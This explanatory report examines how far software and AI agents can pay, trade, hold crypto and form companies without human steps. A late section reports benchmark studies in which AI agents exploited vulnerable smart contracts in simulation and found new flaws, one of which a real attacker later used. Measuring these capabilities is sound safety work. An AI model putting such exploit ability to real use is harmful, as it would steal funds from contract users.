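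BEA also discontinued the account in July 2024, according to its *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics*, which lists it among products affected by budget or resource constraints. The data stop at 2022. For foreign trade, BEA still measures services that sellers could deliver mainly over a network. Its *Digital Economy* web page explains that, for many services, nobody knows how delivery actually took place. This measure comes closer to what software can reach than the old account did, but it covers only trade across borders. Payments are easier to measure because the systems that carry them count their own traffic.

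### Economies of agents and robots

In June 2026 BEA's director promised that within the year the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, including data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. The agency now calls it the "super intelligence" economy, because an executive order of September 29 changed the term across the executive branch.

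A May 2026 policy brief from the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE 2026) treated the AI sector as an economy and estimated its "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of BEA's figure for the digital economy in 2022. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP was growing at about 2,600 percent a year. That rate mostly reflects improvements in what computing and algorithms deliver for the same money. It doesn't measure whether AI has gained access to more systems, such as bank accounts, court filings or valves.

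In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) tried to cover physical work as well. They collected figures on AI investment, companies' use of AI, industrial robots and data centers' electricity use, and kept them separate because a single index would hide the differences. They concluded that the conditions for an economy of software agents and robots are already visible, but acknowledged that they did not measure how much work people fully delegate to agents. Measuring that would require company records of delegated tasks, robot use and how often people override the machines, and no such data exist worldwide. There is also no complete count of the industrial devices that accept remote commands.

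Robot counts also don't show whose software controls each robot. A welding robot that runs a program stored in its own controller, with no connection outside the factory, counts the same as one that takes its instructions over a network.

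## Payments, banking and securities trading

Software handles payments more completely than almost any other part of commerce. A payment changes records at two or more banks, so nothing physical has to move. The work left for people is mostly approving payments and investigating suspicious ones.

### Paying a 50,000 euro invoice

Suppose a company in Lyon wants its accounting program to pay the 50,000 euros it owes a supplier in Rotterdam. People have to set this up once. A bank must identify the company and whoever controls it before opening an account, and someone with authority over the account must connect the program to it.

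When the invoice arrives, the program compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and schedules the payment if all three match. Payments law doesn't require a person to approve the invoice, but many companies do, and some require two approvals for large amounts. A company can skip approval for suppliers it knows, but it then risks paying a forged invoice that matches a real order.

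The program then sends the bank the amount, the supplier's name and the account number. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's law on instant payments, the bank must check the name against the account before it lets the customer authorize the transfer. If the two don't match, the bank warns the customer that the money may reach someone else. A person could step in at this point, but the program could also cancel the payment or go ahead. If the bank checks correctly and the customer pays the wrong account anyway, the bank is not liable. Companies that submit payments in batches can opt out of the check.

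Authorization is the main required human step. EU banks must normally apply strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the detailed rules, lists the cases in which a bank may skip this. The exemptions for small and low-risk payments have ceilings far below 50,000 euros. Another exemption covers repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, so it is more useful for rent than for invoices. If a person has authenticated once to add a supplier to a list of trusted payees, the bank may allow later payments to that supplier without authentication.

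The most important exemption here covers dedicated payment channels that only businesses can use. The European Commission explained that these channels are secured by means other than authenticating a particular individual. The bank has to satisfy its regulator that the channel is as secure as the normal method, and the Dutch central bank, DNB (2019), wants the evidence in advance. Britain kept the exemption after leaving the EU (Financial Conduct Authority, *Article 17 Secure corporate payment processes and protocols*).

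*Exemption of secure corporate payment processes and protocols* records a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) from a bank whose client connects its accounting system through an encrypted line and an API to pay its staff. The EBA replied that the exemption covers starting payments but not reading the account. The Lyon company's program could thus send 50,000 euros unaided, but a person would have to sign in before it could download the statement showing the payment. A separate exemption lets customers view their balance and recent payments for a period after signing in, so the person is needed only occasionally.

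The bank also checks for fraud and for payments to anyone under sanctions. Screening the names on every transfer flags many, and the large majority turn out to be harmless when someone reviews them. An ordinary transfer can wait for a compliance officer to review it, but an instant transfer can't, so banks were rejecting the flagged ones. To prevent this, the 2024 regulation requires banks to check their customers against EU asset freezes at least once a day and to stop screening individual instant transfers for that purpose. Banks can still act on suspected money laundering, which may require a person to review the transfer.

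The remaining stages are clearing, in which the banks exchange payment messages and work out who owes what, and settlement, in which money moves between the banks. In an instant transfer, the Lyon bank sets aside the 50,000 euros and sends the transfer on. The Rotterdam bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the order, at any hour on any day. If no confirmation arrives in time, the Lyon bank restores the payer's balance. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) notes that the European scheme no longer sets a maximum amount. Once the money arrives, the supplier's program matches the payment with its invoice.

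When a company pays a known supplier through a corporate banking channel and the payment triggers no alarm, no person has to act at any stage. At a small firm that uses ordinary online banking, the owner will usually need to approve the payment on a phone.

Banks rarely publish straight-through processing rates, which would show how often payments go through without manual handling. The closest official figure comes from the ECB (2026), which found that customers in the euro area started about 95 percent of credit transfers electronically, rather than on paper, in the second half of 2025. That share includes transfers a person makes in an app as well as those a program starts on its own, and it doesn't show how many stopped for a manual check.

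### The main payment rails

A payment rail is a network for moving money, together with its rules. Batch systems, such as the US automated clearinghouse (ACH), process payments in groups. Instant systems process each payment separately, around the clock. The US has two instant systems, FedNow from the Federal Reserve and RTP from the bank-owned Clearing House. Brazil's central bank runs another, Pix, and India's banks use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). For most international payments, banks without a direct link pass the money along a chain of correspondent banks that hold accounts with one another.

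| Rail | Speed | Getting money back | Access for programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Approval in seconds, money to the merchant in a day or more | The cardholder can dispute a charge, often for months | Easy with stored card details, though the card issuer may ask the holder to confirm |
| Batch transfers (ACH, SEPA credit transfer) | Same day to a few business days | Consumers can dispute debits. Senders of credits mostly have to ask for a return | Bank files and APIs, mainly for businesses |
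| SEPA Instant | 10 seconds | The payer's bank may send one recall request per transfer | Same channels as ordinary transfers |
| FedNow and RTP | Seconds | The sender can ask, and the recipient may refuse | Through banks that offer sending |
| Pix | Seconds | A fraud procedure can return whatever is left in the recipient's account | Bank apps and business APIs |
| UPI | Seconds | Complaint procedures for errors, but no card-style right of dispute | The payer normally enters a PIN, with exceptions for small and recurring payments |
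| Correspondent banking | Minutes to days | Each bank in the chain has to cooperate | Corporate bank connections |

Cards are the safest payment method for a program that makes mistakes, because the cardholder can dispute a payment afterwards. With instant payments, a thief can move the money on within minutes. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) lists a proposed procedure for recovering part of the money when the fraudster's account no longer holds the full sum. The council, which writes the rules for the European schemes, was still consulting on the proposal in May.

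Instant payments are spreading quickly in Europe. The council counted 10.1 billion in 2025, up 73 percent on 2024, and put their share of credit transfers at 35.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The ECB's figure is 25 percent, but it covers the second half of 2025 and only transfers through euro-area retail payment systems. American businesses still rely mostly on slower batches. PYMNTS reported in *ACH B2B Volume Hits 8.1 Billion Payments* that 1.4 billion of the ACH network's 35.2 billion payments in a year, or 4 percent, were same-day.

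Correspondent payments vary most in speed. A 2022 study by the central banks' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, using data from the messaging network Swift, found a median time of under two hours, but more than two days on some of the slowest routes. Most of the delay occurred at the recipient's bank, and its causes included capital controls and short business hours, which faster software at the sending bank would not change.

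### Cash, cheques and electronic payments

Central banks' counts of non-cash payments look very different by number and by value.

| Method | Euro area, second half of 2025: number | Value | US, 2024: number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 57% | about 1.5% | 79% | 8% |
| Credit transfers and direct debits (ACH in the US) | 35% | 97% | 17% | 74% |
| Cheques | under 1% | about 1% at most | 4% | 17% |

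The euro-area figures come from the ECB, and the remainder is mostly e-money. The US figures come from the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*, which leaves out wire transfers, the usual way to pay very large sums.

The two measures differ because people pay for groceries by card, while companies pay each other by transfer. The average euro-area card payment was about 39 euros, and the average credit transfer was about 6,100. The gap widens when banks' own business is included. Euro-area systems for large payments settled 75 million payments in six months, compared with 60 billion in the retail systems, but those 75 million, roughly one payment in 800, made up 88 percent of the value. Value also counts the same money each time it moves. Euro-area credit transfers totaled 109 trillion euros in half a year, several times the euro area's annual output.

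Cheques are the main American exception to electronic payment. They fell from 59 percent of payments by number in 2000 to 4 percent in 2024, but the average cheque grew from $945 to $2,653, and cheques still moved $24 trillion in 2024. Accounting software prints many business cheques and banks exchange images of them, so paper cheques don't always require much manual work, though a person or machine still has to open the envelopes.

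Cash doesn't appear in these totals, so central banks estimate its use by asking people to keep payment diaries. The ECB's *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area 2024* (2024) found that people used cash for 52 percent of payments in shops and other physical places by number, and 39 percent by value. The share by number ranged from 22 percent in the Netherlands to 67 percent in Malta. Since three-quarters of everyday payments took place in person, these cash payments made up about 39 percent of all everyday payments by number, including those online. In the US, cash accounted for 14 percent of consumers' payments in 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026).

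So software reaches nearly all the money that moves between companies and banks, but in the euro area it still doesn't reach a large minority of the payments ordinary people make. As in the earlier example of offices and heating, the reachable share depends on the weights, in this case whether payments are weighted by value or by number.

### Permission to read and permission to pay

Open banking lets customers give another company's software access to their bank accounts. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in 2018, required banks to provide this access and defined two types of service that use it. Account information services, such as budgeting apps, read balances and transactions. Payment initiation services start transfers from the account, for example when a shop lets customers pay by bank transfer instead of by card.

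These permissions also differ in how long they last. One sign-in can let an app read an account for months, but a payment service normally needs the customer to authenticate each new transfer. A program can therefore read accounts unattended for long stretches, but it usually can't make payments unattended unless an exemption applies.

In *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), the lawyer Scott McInnes gave three reasons why open banking had disappointed in the EU. Banks' interfaces were sometimes unreliable or incomplete, regulators struggled to enforce the ban on obstacles to access, and banks had to build access for potential competitors without charging them. He expects new EU legislation to address the first two but not the third. The legislation will also give customers dashboards where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have granted.

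That legislation is close to adoption. According to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026, and the European Parliament still had to vote. Most of the new rules are in the Payment Services Regulation, which applies 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*. The regulation would therefore apply from the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

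In Britain, a customer can set up variable recurring payments by authenticating once and setting limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month. A company can then take varying amounts within those limits. The largest banks must support this when customers move money between their own accounts, and the industry has been working to extend it to payments to businesses.

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in October 2024 that would have made banks share account data, free of charge, with firms the customer chose. A federal court blocked its enforcement a year later while the bureau reconsidered it, so access has depended largely on private agreements between banks and data companies. The rule created no right to start payments. But going from reading account data to taking payments is easier in the US, because a company with a customer's account details and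 authorization can collect money by ACH debit.

### Letting AI agents pay

In 2025 several companies launched ways for AI agents to pay on someone's behalf. They all need to show that the customer agreed, but they do so in different ways.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what the customer has allowed. A customer who is present signs a mandate for a specific basket and price. For purchases made while the customer is absent, the agent relies on a mandate signed in advance, with conditions such as a price limit. The agent presents the mandate, which the merchant and payment companies can keep as evidence. The protocol covers cards, bank transfers and stablecoins.

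Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The customer sets limits, and the card network can check the agent's payments against them. In the system that OpenAI built with Stripe, a payments company, the agent prepared each purchase, but the buyer had to confirm it inside ChatGPT. Stripe issued a token valid only for that merchant and up to a set amount.

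At launch, these schemes left most losses to existing rules. With a card, the issuer or the merchant usually bears the cost of fraud, depending on how the issuer authenticated the buyer. An agent that buys the wrong thing within its limits is a harder case, because the customer authorized it to buy. Under US rules on bank accounts, if a customer gives someone else the means of access, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. How this applies to a program is unsettled. The new EU regulation will give consumers a refund when a fraudster impersonating their bank tricks them into paying, but the refund doesn't cover an agent's own mistake.

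Measured use of AI agents to make payments has been tiny. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions, in a year when Americans probably made close to 200 billion card payments. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would let merchants use their own checkouts because the first version of its built-in checkout hadn't been flexible enough. The true number of agent payments is unknown, because an agent can also fill in a saved card number on an ordinary website, and that payment may look like any other online purchase.

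### Securities trading

Exchanges have long used software to match buyers with sellers, but how often a program also decides what to order remains uncertain. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order, with little or no human intervention. Someone who types an order into a phone is not trading algorithmically, even if no one else handles the order.

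The best-known estimates of algorithmic trading are old and measure different things. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that estimates for high-frequency trading, a very fast form of algorithmic trading, were typically half of US share volume or more. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2014 that high-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value of EU share trading counting only specialist firms, and 43 percent counting any firm whose orders last a very short time. The total for all algorithmic trading in shares must be higher. Figures of 70 or 80 percent circulate widely, usually without a published method. A 2020 report from a committee of central banks estimated that programs that split up and time large orders accounted for 10 to 20 percent of spot currency trading. Dealers still negotiate many large corporate bond trades by phone or chat.

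A person has to open the brokerage account, but several brokers then let even small customers trade through an API. People mainly set limits and monitor the trading. US brokers must have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, and EU firms that trade by algorithm must monitor that trading and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Such limits matter because faulty software can cause large losses within minutes. In August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million before its staff stopped the orders.

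## Cryptocurrency and smart contracts

The company in Lyon could connect its accounting program to a bank account only after the bank had verified the company's identity. On a public blockchain, a program can open an account without applying to anyone. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and update by shared rules. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records payments in its own currency, while Ethereum's also stores and runs programs.

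### How a program opens an account and pays from it

The program first picks a very large random number, its private key. From this it calculates a public key, and from that a short address, which works like an account number. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the address to the private key. The computer doesn't need an internet connection, and no one else learns of the account until money arrives.

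Anyone who knows the address can send money to it. The first money has to come from somebody, such as the program's owner or a customer. On Ethereum the program normally also needs some ether, the network's own currency, to pay fees.

To make a payment, the program writes a transaction that contains the recipient's address, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. It then uses the private key to calculate a signature, a code that only the holder of that key could have produced. Other computers can check the signature without receiving the key.

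The program sends the signed transaction to one computer on the network, which passes it to others until it reaches the validators. These are computers whose operators have each deposited at least 32 ether, which they can lose for breaking the rules. Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator to propose a block, a batch of transactions, and others check it and vote on it. After about 15 minutes, reversing the payment would cost an attacker a large part of all the ether validators have deposited.

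The fee depends on how much computing the transaction needs and how busy the network is. A plain transfer of ether has long used 21,000 units of computing, called gas. An ether cost roughly $1,700 in late November 2026. At that price, if each unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether, the fee is 0.000021 × $1,700, or just under 4 cents.

None of these steps requires a name or a person. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, describes open-source tools such as OpenClaw that let people set up agents that manage cryptocurrency and trade on their own. But controlling money is different from owning it. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes blockchains as the foundation for AI agents' finances, concedes that agents cannot enter contracts or be meaningfully held accountable. And because the network checks only the signature, anyone who copies the key has the same power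 over the money as the program, and whoever runs the computer the program is on can usually copy it.

### Programs that hold money themselves

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and transfers assets. It has an address and a balance like any other account, but no private key, so only its code can move the money. The code runs when someone sends the contract a transaction. Every validator runs it on the same data and gets the same result. If any step fails, the whole transaction is reversed, but the sender still pays the fee.

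Many contracts that exchange one currency for another use a short formula to set the price, and no person approves the trade. Suppose a contract holds 100 ether and 170,000 USDC, a stablecoin worth about a dollar. The product of the two balances, here 17 million, must not fall. A customer who pays in 1 ether raises the ether balance to 101, so the contract must keep 17,000,000 / 101, or about 168,317 USDC, and pays out the other 1,683. A customer who pays in 10 ether instead gets about 15,455 USDC, or 1,545 per ether, because larger trades move the price further. Most such contracts also charge a small fee.

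Lending contracts use collateral instead of credit checks, since a contract can't sue a borrower who disappears. A borrower might deposit ether worth $1,500 and borrow 1,000 USDC. If the ether falls below a set value, say $1,200, the contract lets anyone repay the debt and take ether worth slightly more than the amount repaid. The contract can't start this itself, but traders keep the difference, so they run programs that watch for such loans around the clock.

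### Where permission is still needed

Blockchains such as Ethereum are permissionless, meaning that any person or program can create an address, send transactions, publish contracts and use most contracts published by others without getting an account approved. Some assets and actions still require permission.

The main exception is stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually a dollar. Companies issue the largest ones and back them with reserves such as cash and government debt. Tether's USDT makes up 62.8 percent of the supply and Circle's USDC 25.1 percent, according to The Block's *Stablecoin supply drops $14.2 billion in largest contraction since 2022 bear market* (2026). Both companies can block an address, which stops its owner from moving the company's tokens. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where funds came from, Circle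 blocked addresses linked to it. Tether has frozen more than $2 billion of its tokens, largely at the request of law enforcement.

No company can freeze ether in this way, but its price swings widely, so a program has to choose between the risk of a freeze and the risk of a volatile price. Stablecoins can also lose their fixed value. USD1, one of the smaller ones, briefly fell to $0.94 in late November 2026, according to *Stablecoins* (2026), a German article relaying a report by the exchange KuCoin.

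In the US, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order and to hold safe reserves worth at least as much as the tokens. The EU has required issuers to have authorization since June 2024, and several exchanges stopped offering USDT to European customers because Tether had not obtained it. A broader US bill on crypto markets stalled in the Senate in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington* concluded that this left stablecoins as the only regulated digital asset in the US.

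Most holders turn tokens into bank money through an exchange, and in most large economies exchanges must verify their customers' identities. A program can't pass that check, but its owner can pass it once and then let the program sell tokens and withdraw dollars through the exchange's API.

Each validator also chooses which transactions go into its block. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, many Ethereum validators took ready-made blocks from suppliers that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. In November 2022 these suppliers provided more than 70 percent of blocks. The transactions still went through because other validators included them, but they took longer. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

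A smart contract can read only data on its own blockchain, so one that lends against ether needs an oracle, a service that posts outside information such as prices to the blockchain. In November 2020 the stablecoin DAI briefly rose to about $1.30 on an exchange whose prices the lending contract Compound relied on. Following its rules correctly, the contract overvalued its borrowers' DAI debts by 30 percent, and other users liquidated loans worth about $89 million.

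The network's users can even change the ledger if enough of them agree to run different software. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum, raised ether worth about $150 million. That June, a thief used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals for several weeks, and in July most of the network switched to a version of Ethereum that moved the stolen ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Users who objected kept running the old version, which left the ether with the thief and still exists as Ethereum Classic.

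### Supply, transfers and deposits

The Block put the stablecoin supply just below $280 billion on November 11, 2026. EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026) gave $289.07 billion a day later. The figures probably differ because the trackers include different tokens. Both reported a fall of more than $14 billion in 30 days, the steepest since 2022. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reported that the supply had also shrunk over the year. Much of the supply is held for trading. An analyst quoted by Partz, in *Stablecoin redemptions hit $12B in 30 days, echoing 2022 bear market*, estimated that exchanges hold 51 percent of the USDT on Ethereum.

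Raw totals of stablecoin transfers are much larger than adjusted ones because they include exchanges moving money between their own addresses and trading programs passing the same dollars back and forth. Partz reports that holders moved a raw total of about $157 billion of USDT and USDC a day in the last quarter of 2026, up from an average of $130 billion in 2025. Andreessen's firm, which invests heavily in crypto, estimated in October 2025 that stablecoin transfers over the past year came to $46 trillion, or $9 trillion without these internal and repeated transfers. The adjusted total is less than a tenth of what euro-area bank customers sent by credit transfer in half a year.

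Lending and exchange contracts hold far less crypto than people transfer. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says that smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion of crypto assets. Such totals often count the same money more than once. If a user deposits $100 of ether in one contract, receives a token as a receipt, and uses that token as collateral in a second contract, the two deposits add up to $200. The total also rises and falls with the price of ether, even if nobody deposits or withdraws anything.

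### Programs paying programs

Card fees make very small payments impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments, 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. On a one-cent purchase, that fee is about 30 times the price. A program that buys data one request at a time therefore needs another way to pay.

The most widely used one is x402, developed by Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, and the internet company Cloudflare. It is named after 402, a code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required". When a program requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with this code and a price. The program signs an authorization to transfer stablecoins and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. No person has to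 approve the payment.

x402's traffic is also easy to inflate because facilitators pay the network fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a network that Coinbase runs. It traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards. By number, 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or around a closed loop, and another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identifiable seller, though up to $20.3 million may have been real trade. The paper calculates that anyone could generate the same number of payments for about $356,000 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

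Even genuine payments may not come from AI agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three networks. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half. He estimated that 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remainder, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, came from agents. His tests exclude payers that always pay the same price, so they may miss agents that buy only one service.

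Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 on Base in 30 days, an average of about five cents. They found 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers, which they took as a sign of a market built on frequent small purchases. Ling and colleagues' findings suggest instead that many of the sellers are wallets belonging to the buyers.

Averages are also unreliable here because a few large payments dominate the value. Visa, which commissioned its own study, says the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, but its totals of $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents. According to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis, more than 87 percent of payments are for ten cents or less, but payments of a dollar or more make up 95 percent of the value. Wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports the first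 figure, and TFTC, an outlet that favors Bitcoin, reports the second.

TFTC also objects to calling these payments permissionless, because they depend on Circle, which issues the stablecoin, and on Coinbase, which controls the network. The objection seems fair, since Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value sent through x402 was in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

### What a program could pay for directly

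Suppose a program runs a small poster business with a printer in a rented room. It earns USDC and has costs of $1,000 a month. The amounts are invented. The table shows which costs the program could pay directly from its own address.

| Cost | Amount | Paid directly in stablecoins? | What conversion involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $200 | Yes, from hosts and AI services that accept them | Large cloud providers usually charge a card or bank account |
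| Data | $50 | Yes, from x402 sellers | Many established suppliers sell subscriptions and want ordinary payment |
| Freelance designer | $300 | Only if the designer agrees | The designer, or the program's owner, changes the tokens into bank money |
| Rent | $350 | Rarely | The landlord normally wants a bank transfer, and a tenant who can sign a lease |
| Electricity | $100 | Rarely | The utility bills a named customer by bank transfer or card |

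The program could pay $250 directly if it chose suppliers that accept such payments, or $550 if a designer also agreed to be paid that way. The remaining $450 to $750 would have to pass through a regulated firm. The choice of data suppliers would also be narrow. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the main x402 catalog, but the payments for them went to 811 addresses, only 249 of which had ever earned as much as $10.

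The owner could close most of the gap with a company and a payment card. CoinGape's *USDT Hits $183B and USDC Holds $73B* (2026) reports that Coinbase has expanded a partnership to offer businesses stablecoin-backed cards. A program with such a card could pay the electricity bill if the utility takes cards, but the issuer has to identify the business first.

### Losses caused by code

In February 2025 thieves took ether worth about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai, in the largest crypto theft on record. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Investigators found that the thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The theft required the staff's approval, but the page showed them what looked like a routine transfer, and their signatures gave the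 thieves control of the wallet.

Some people called on Ethereum's users to reverse the theft as they had in 2016, but its developers declined. The thieves had already begun moving the ether through many addresses, so undoing the theft would also have undone other people's transactions. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said less than 4 percent of the stolen money was frozen.

An attacker can also steal cryptocurrency by exploiting a flaw in a smart contract, without tricking anyone into signing a transaction. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, through an error in its code. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite this theft in a December 2025 study published with Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI researchers. They tested whether AI agents could carry out such thefts unaided.

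The researchers collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave each agent an hour with a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models, with eight attempts each, succeeded on 207 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models might have read about some of those attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. The three best models succeeded on 19 of these and took up to $4.6 million, 92 percent of it from two contracts.

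Xiao and colleagues concluded that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This holds for the contracts in their benchmark, but the benchmark excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Bybit alone lost more than 300 times the $4.6 million in one such theft.

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits came to light after January 1 of that year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. They estimated that the amount taken by successive models was doubling every 0.7 months. The two studies' dollar totals aren't comparable, because each depends on how much money its contracts held. A model that exploits all 12 contracts can improve its score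 only by taking more money from them.

OpenAI's EVMbench, from February 2026, uses 117 flaws that human auditors had found and tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit them. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that discovery was "the primary bottleneck". OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in its test and may be harder to exploit. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws the benchmark rates as severe cannot be exploited in practice. The company sells contract audits, so it has an interest in how well AI appears to do them.

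All these tests used contracts with known flaws. To see whether agents could find new ones, Xiao and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recently published contracts, again in simulation. Each found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw before labor costs. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of one of the two contracts, and four days after the agents found its flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

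## Government services, company formation and contracts

The program with the poster business had trouble renting a room because landlords want a tenant who can sign a lease. Its owner can solve this by forming a company, which can hold a lease, a bank account and a tax number in its own name. In many places the owner can do this from home, and software can handle much of the paperwork. But someone usually has to prove their identity and take responsibility for the company afterwards.

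### Founding the poster company in three places

To register a company online in Estonia, the owner needs a state-issued chip card that can prove identity online and sign documents. Foreigners can get one through the e-Residency scheme. They apply online, then give fingerprints and collect the card at an embassy or other pick-up point. The owner then enters the company's details in the online business register, signs with the card and pays a fee. A registrar at a county court checks the application, often within a working day. The registration number also serves as the tax number, though registration for value-added tax is separate. Each year, accounting software can send the figures for the annual report to the register, and a person signs the report.

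Companies House, the UK's company registrar, takes applications through its website or from commercial filing software, and usually registers a company within a day. The directors must verify their identities first. The tax authority then posts the company's tax reference to its registered address, so someone has to open the letter before software can use the number. Software can submit the annual accounts and the confirmation statement, a yearly declaration that the company's registered details are correct.

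In Delaware, where many American companies register, the certificate that creates a limited liability company (LLC) must give the company's name and the name and address of a registered agent, a local firm that receives legal papers for it. The state does not ask who the owners are. The IRS, the federal tax authority, requires the application for a tax number to name an individual as the "responsible party". Someone who already has a US taxpayer number can get the company's number online within minutes. A foreign owner without one has to apply by phone, fax or mail.

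In all three places, a bank or payment firm must identify the people behind the company before it opens an account. The table shows what each step needs. "Program" means software can submit the step once a person has set it up.

| Step | Estonia | UK | Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Presence, once, to collect the card | Verified person, online or at a post office | None by the state |
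| Registration | Verified person signs | Program, using the directors' codes | Program, through a formation firm that takes online orders |
| Tax number | Same as the registration number | Sent by post | Named individual applies |
| Bank account | Verified person | Verified person | Verified person |
| Annual filing | Program prepares, verified person signs | Program, using the directors' codes | Program pays a yearly tax, with no annual report to the state |

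Estonia checks the identity of a company's owner before registering the company, while Delaware leaves that check to the IRS and the bank. A Delaware LLC that never needed a bank account or a tax number could therefore exist without any authority knowing who owned it.

### The UK's identity checks

Criminals had long used the UK's cheap online registration to set up companies under false names. Since November 18, 2025, directors and "people with significant control", broadly anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, have had to verify their identities, with existing companies phased in over a year. They can do this online, at a post office or through an authorized agent such as an accountant, according to Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House*. Each person then receives a personal code, and Companies House will not register a new company or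 accept a confirmation statement without the directors' codes.

A program can enter a code as easily as a person can. Companies House also plans to verify the people who file on a company's behalf, but it has postponed this until at least November 2027, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*. For now, a director can verify their identity once and leave much of the later filing to software.

By November 11, 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to the confirmation statement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments. An appointment is a role, so someone with three directorships counts three times, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*. The agency says that better detection stopped more than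 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to register companies, but does not say how many got through.

The first convictions came in September 2026. In one case, described in Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*, a director had signed company accounts while unverified. The court fined her £166 and her co-director £307. He had verified his own identity but had not stopped her from acting. But an unverified director's appointment and actions remain valid, according to Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA*, so a supplier can still enforce a contract that the director signed.

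### Forms and decisions

People call a government service "online" whether software only provides a form to download, also accepts the completed form, or makes the decision. KT Press' *Why Rwanda is Unhappy with Only 11% of Government Services Fully Digitised* (2026) describes how a Rwandan may apply and pay online, but officials then print the application, process it by hand in several departments and ask the applicant to collect the result in person. Rwanda's online portal is popular, but only 11 percent of services are fully digital, according to the country's own governance scorecard.

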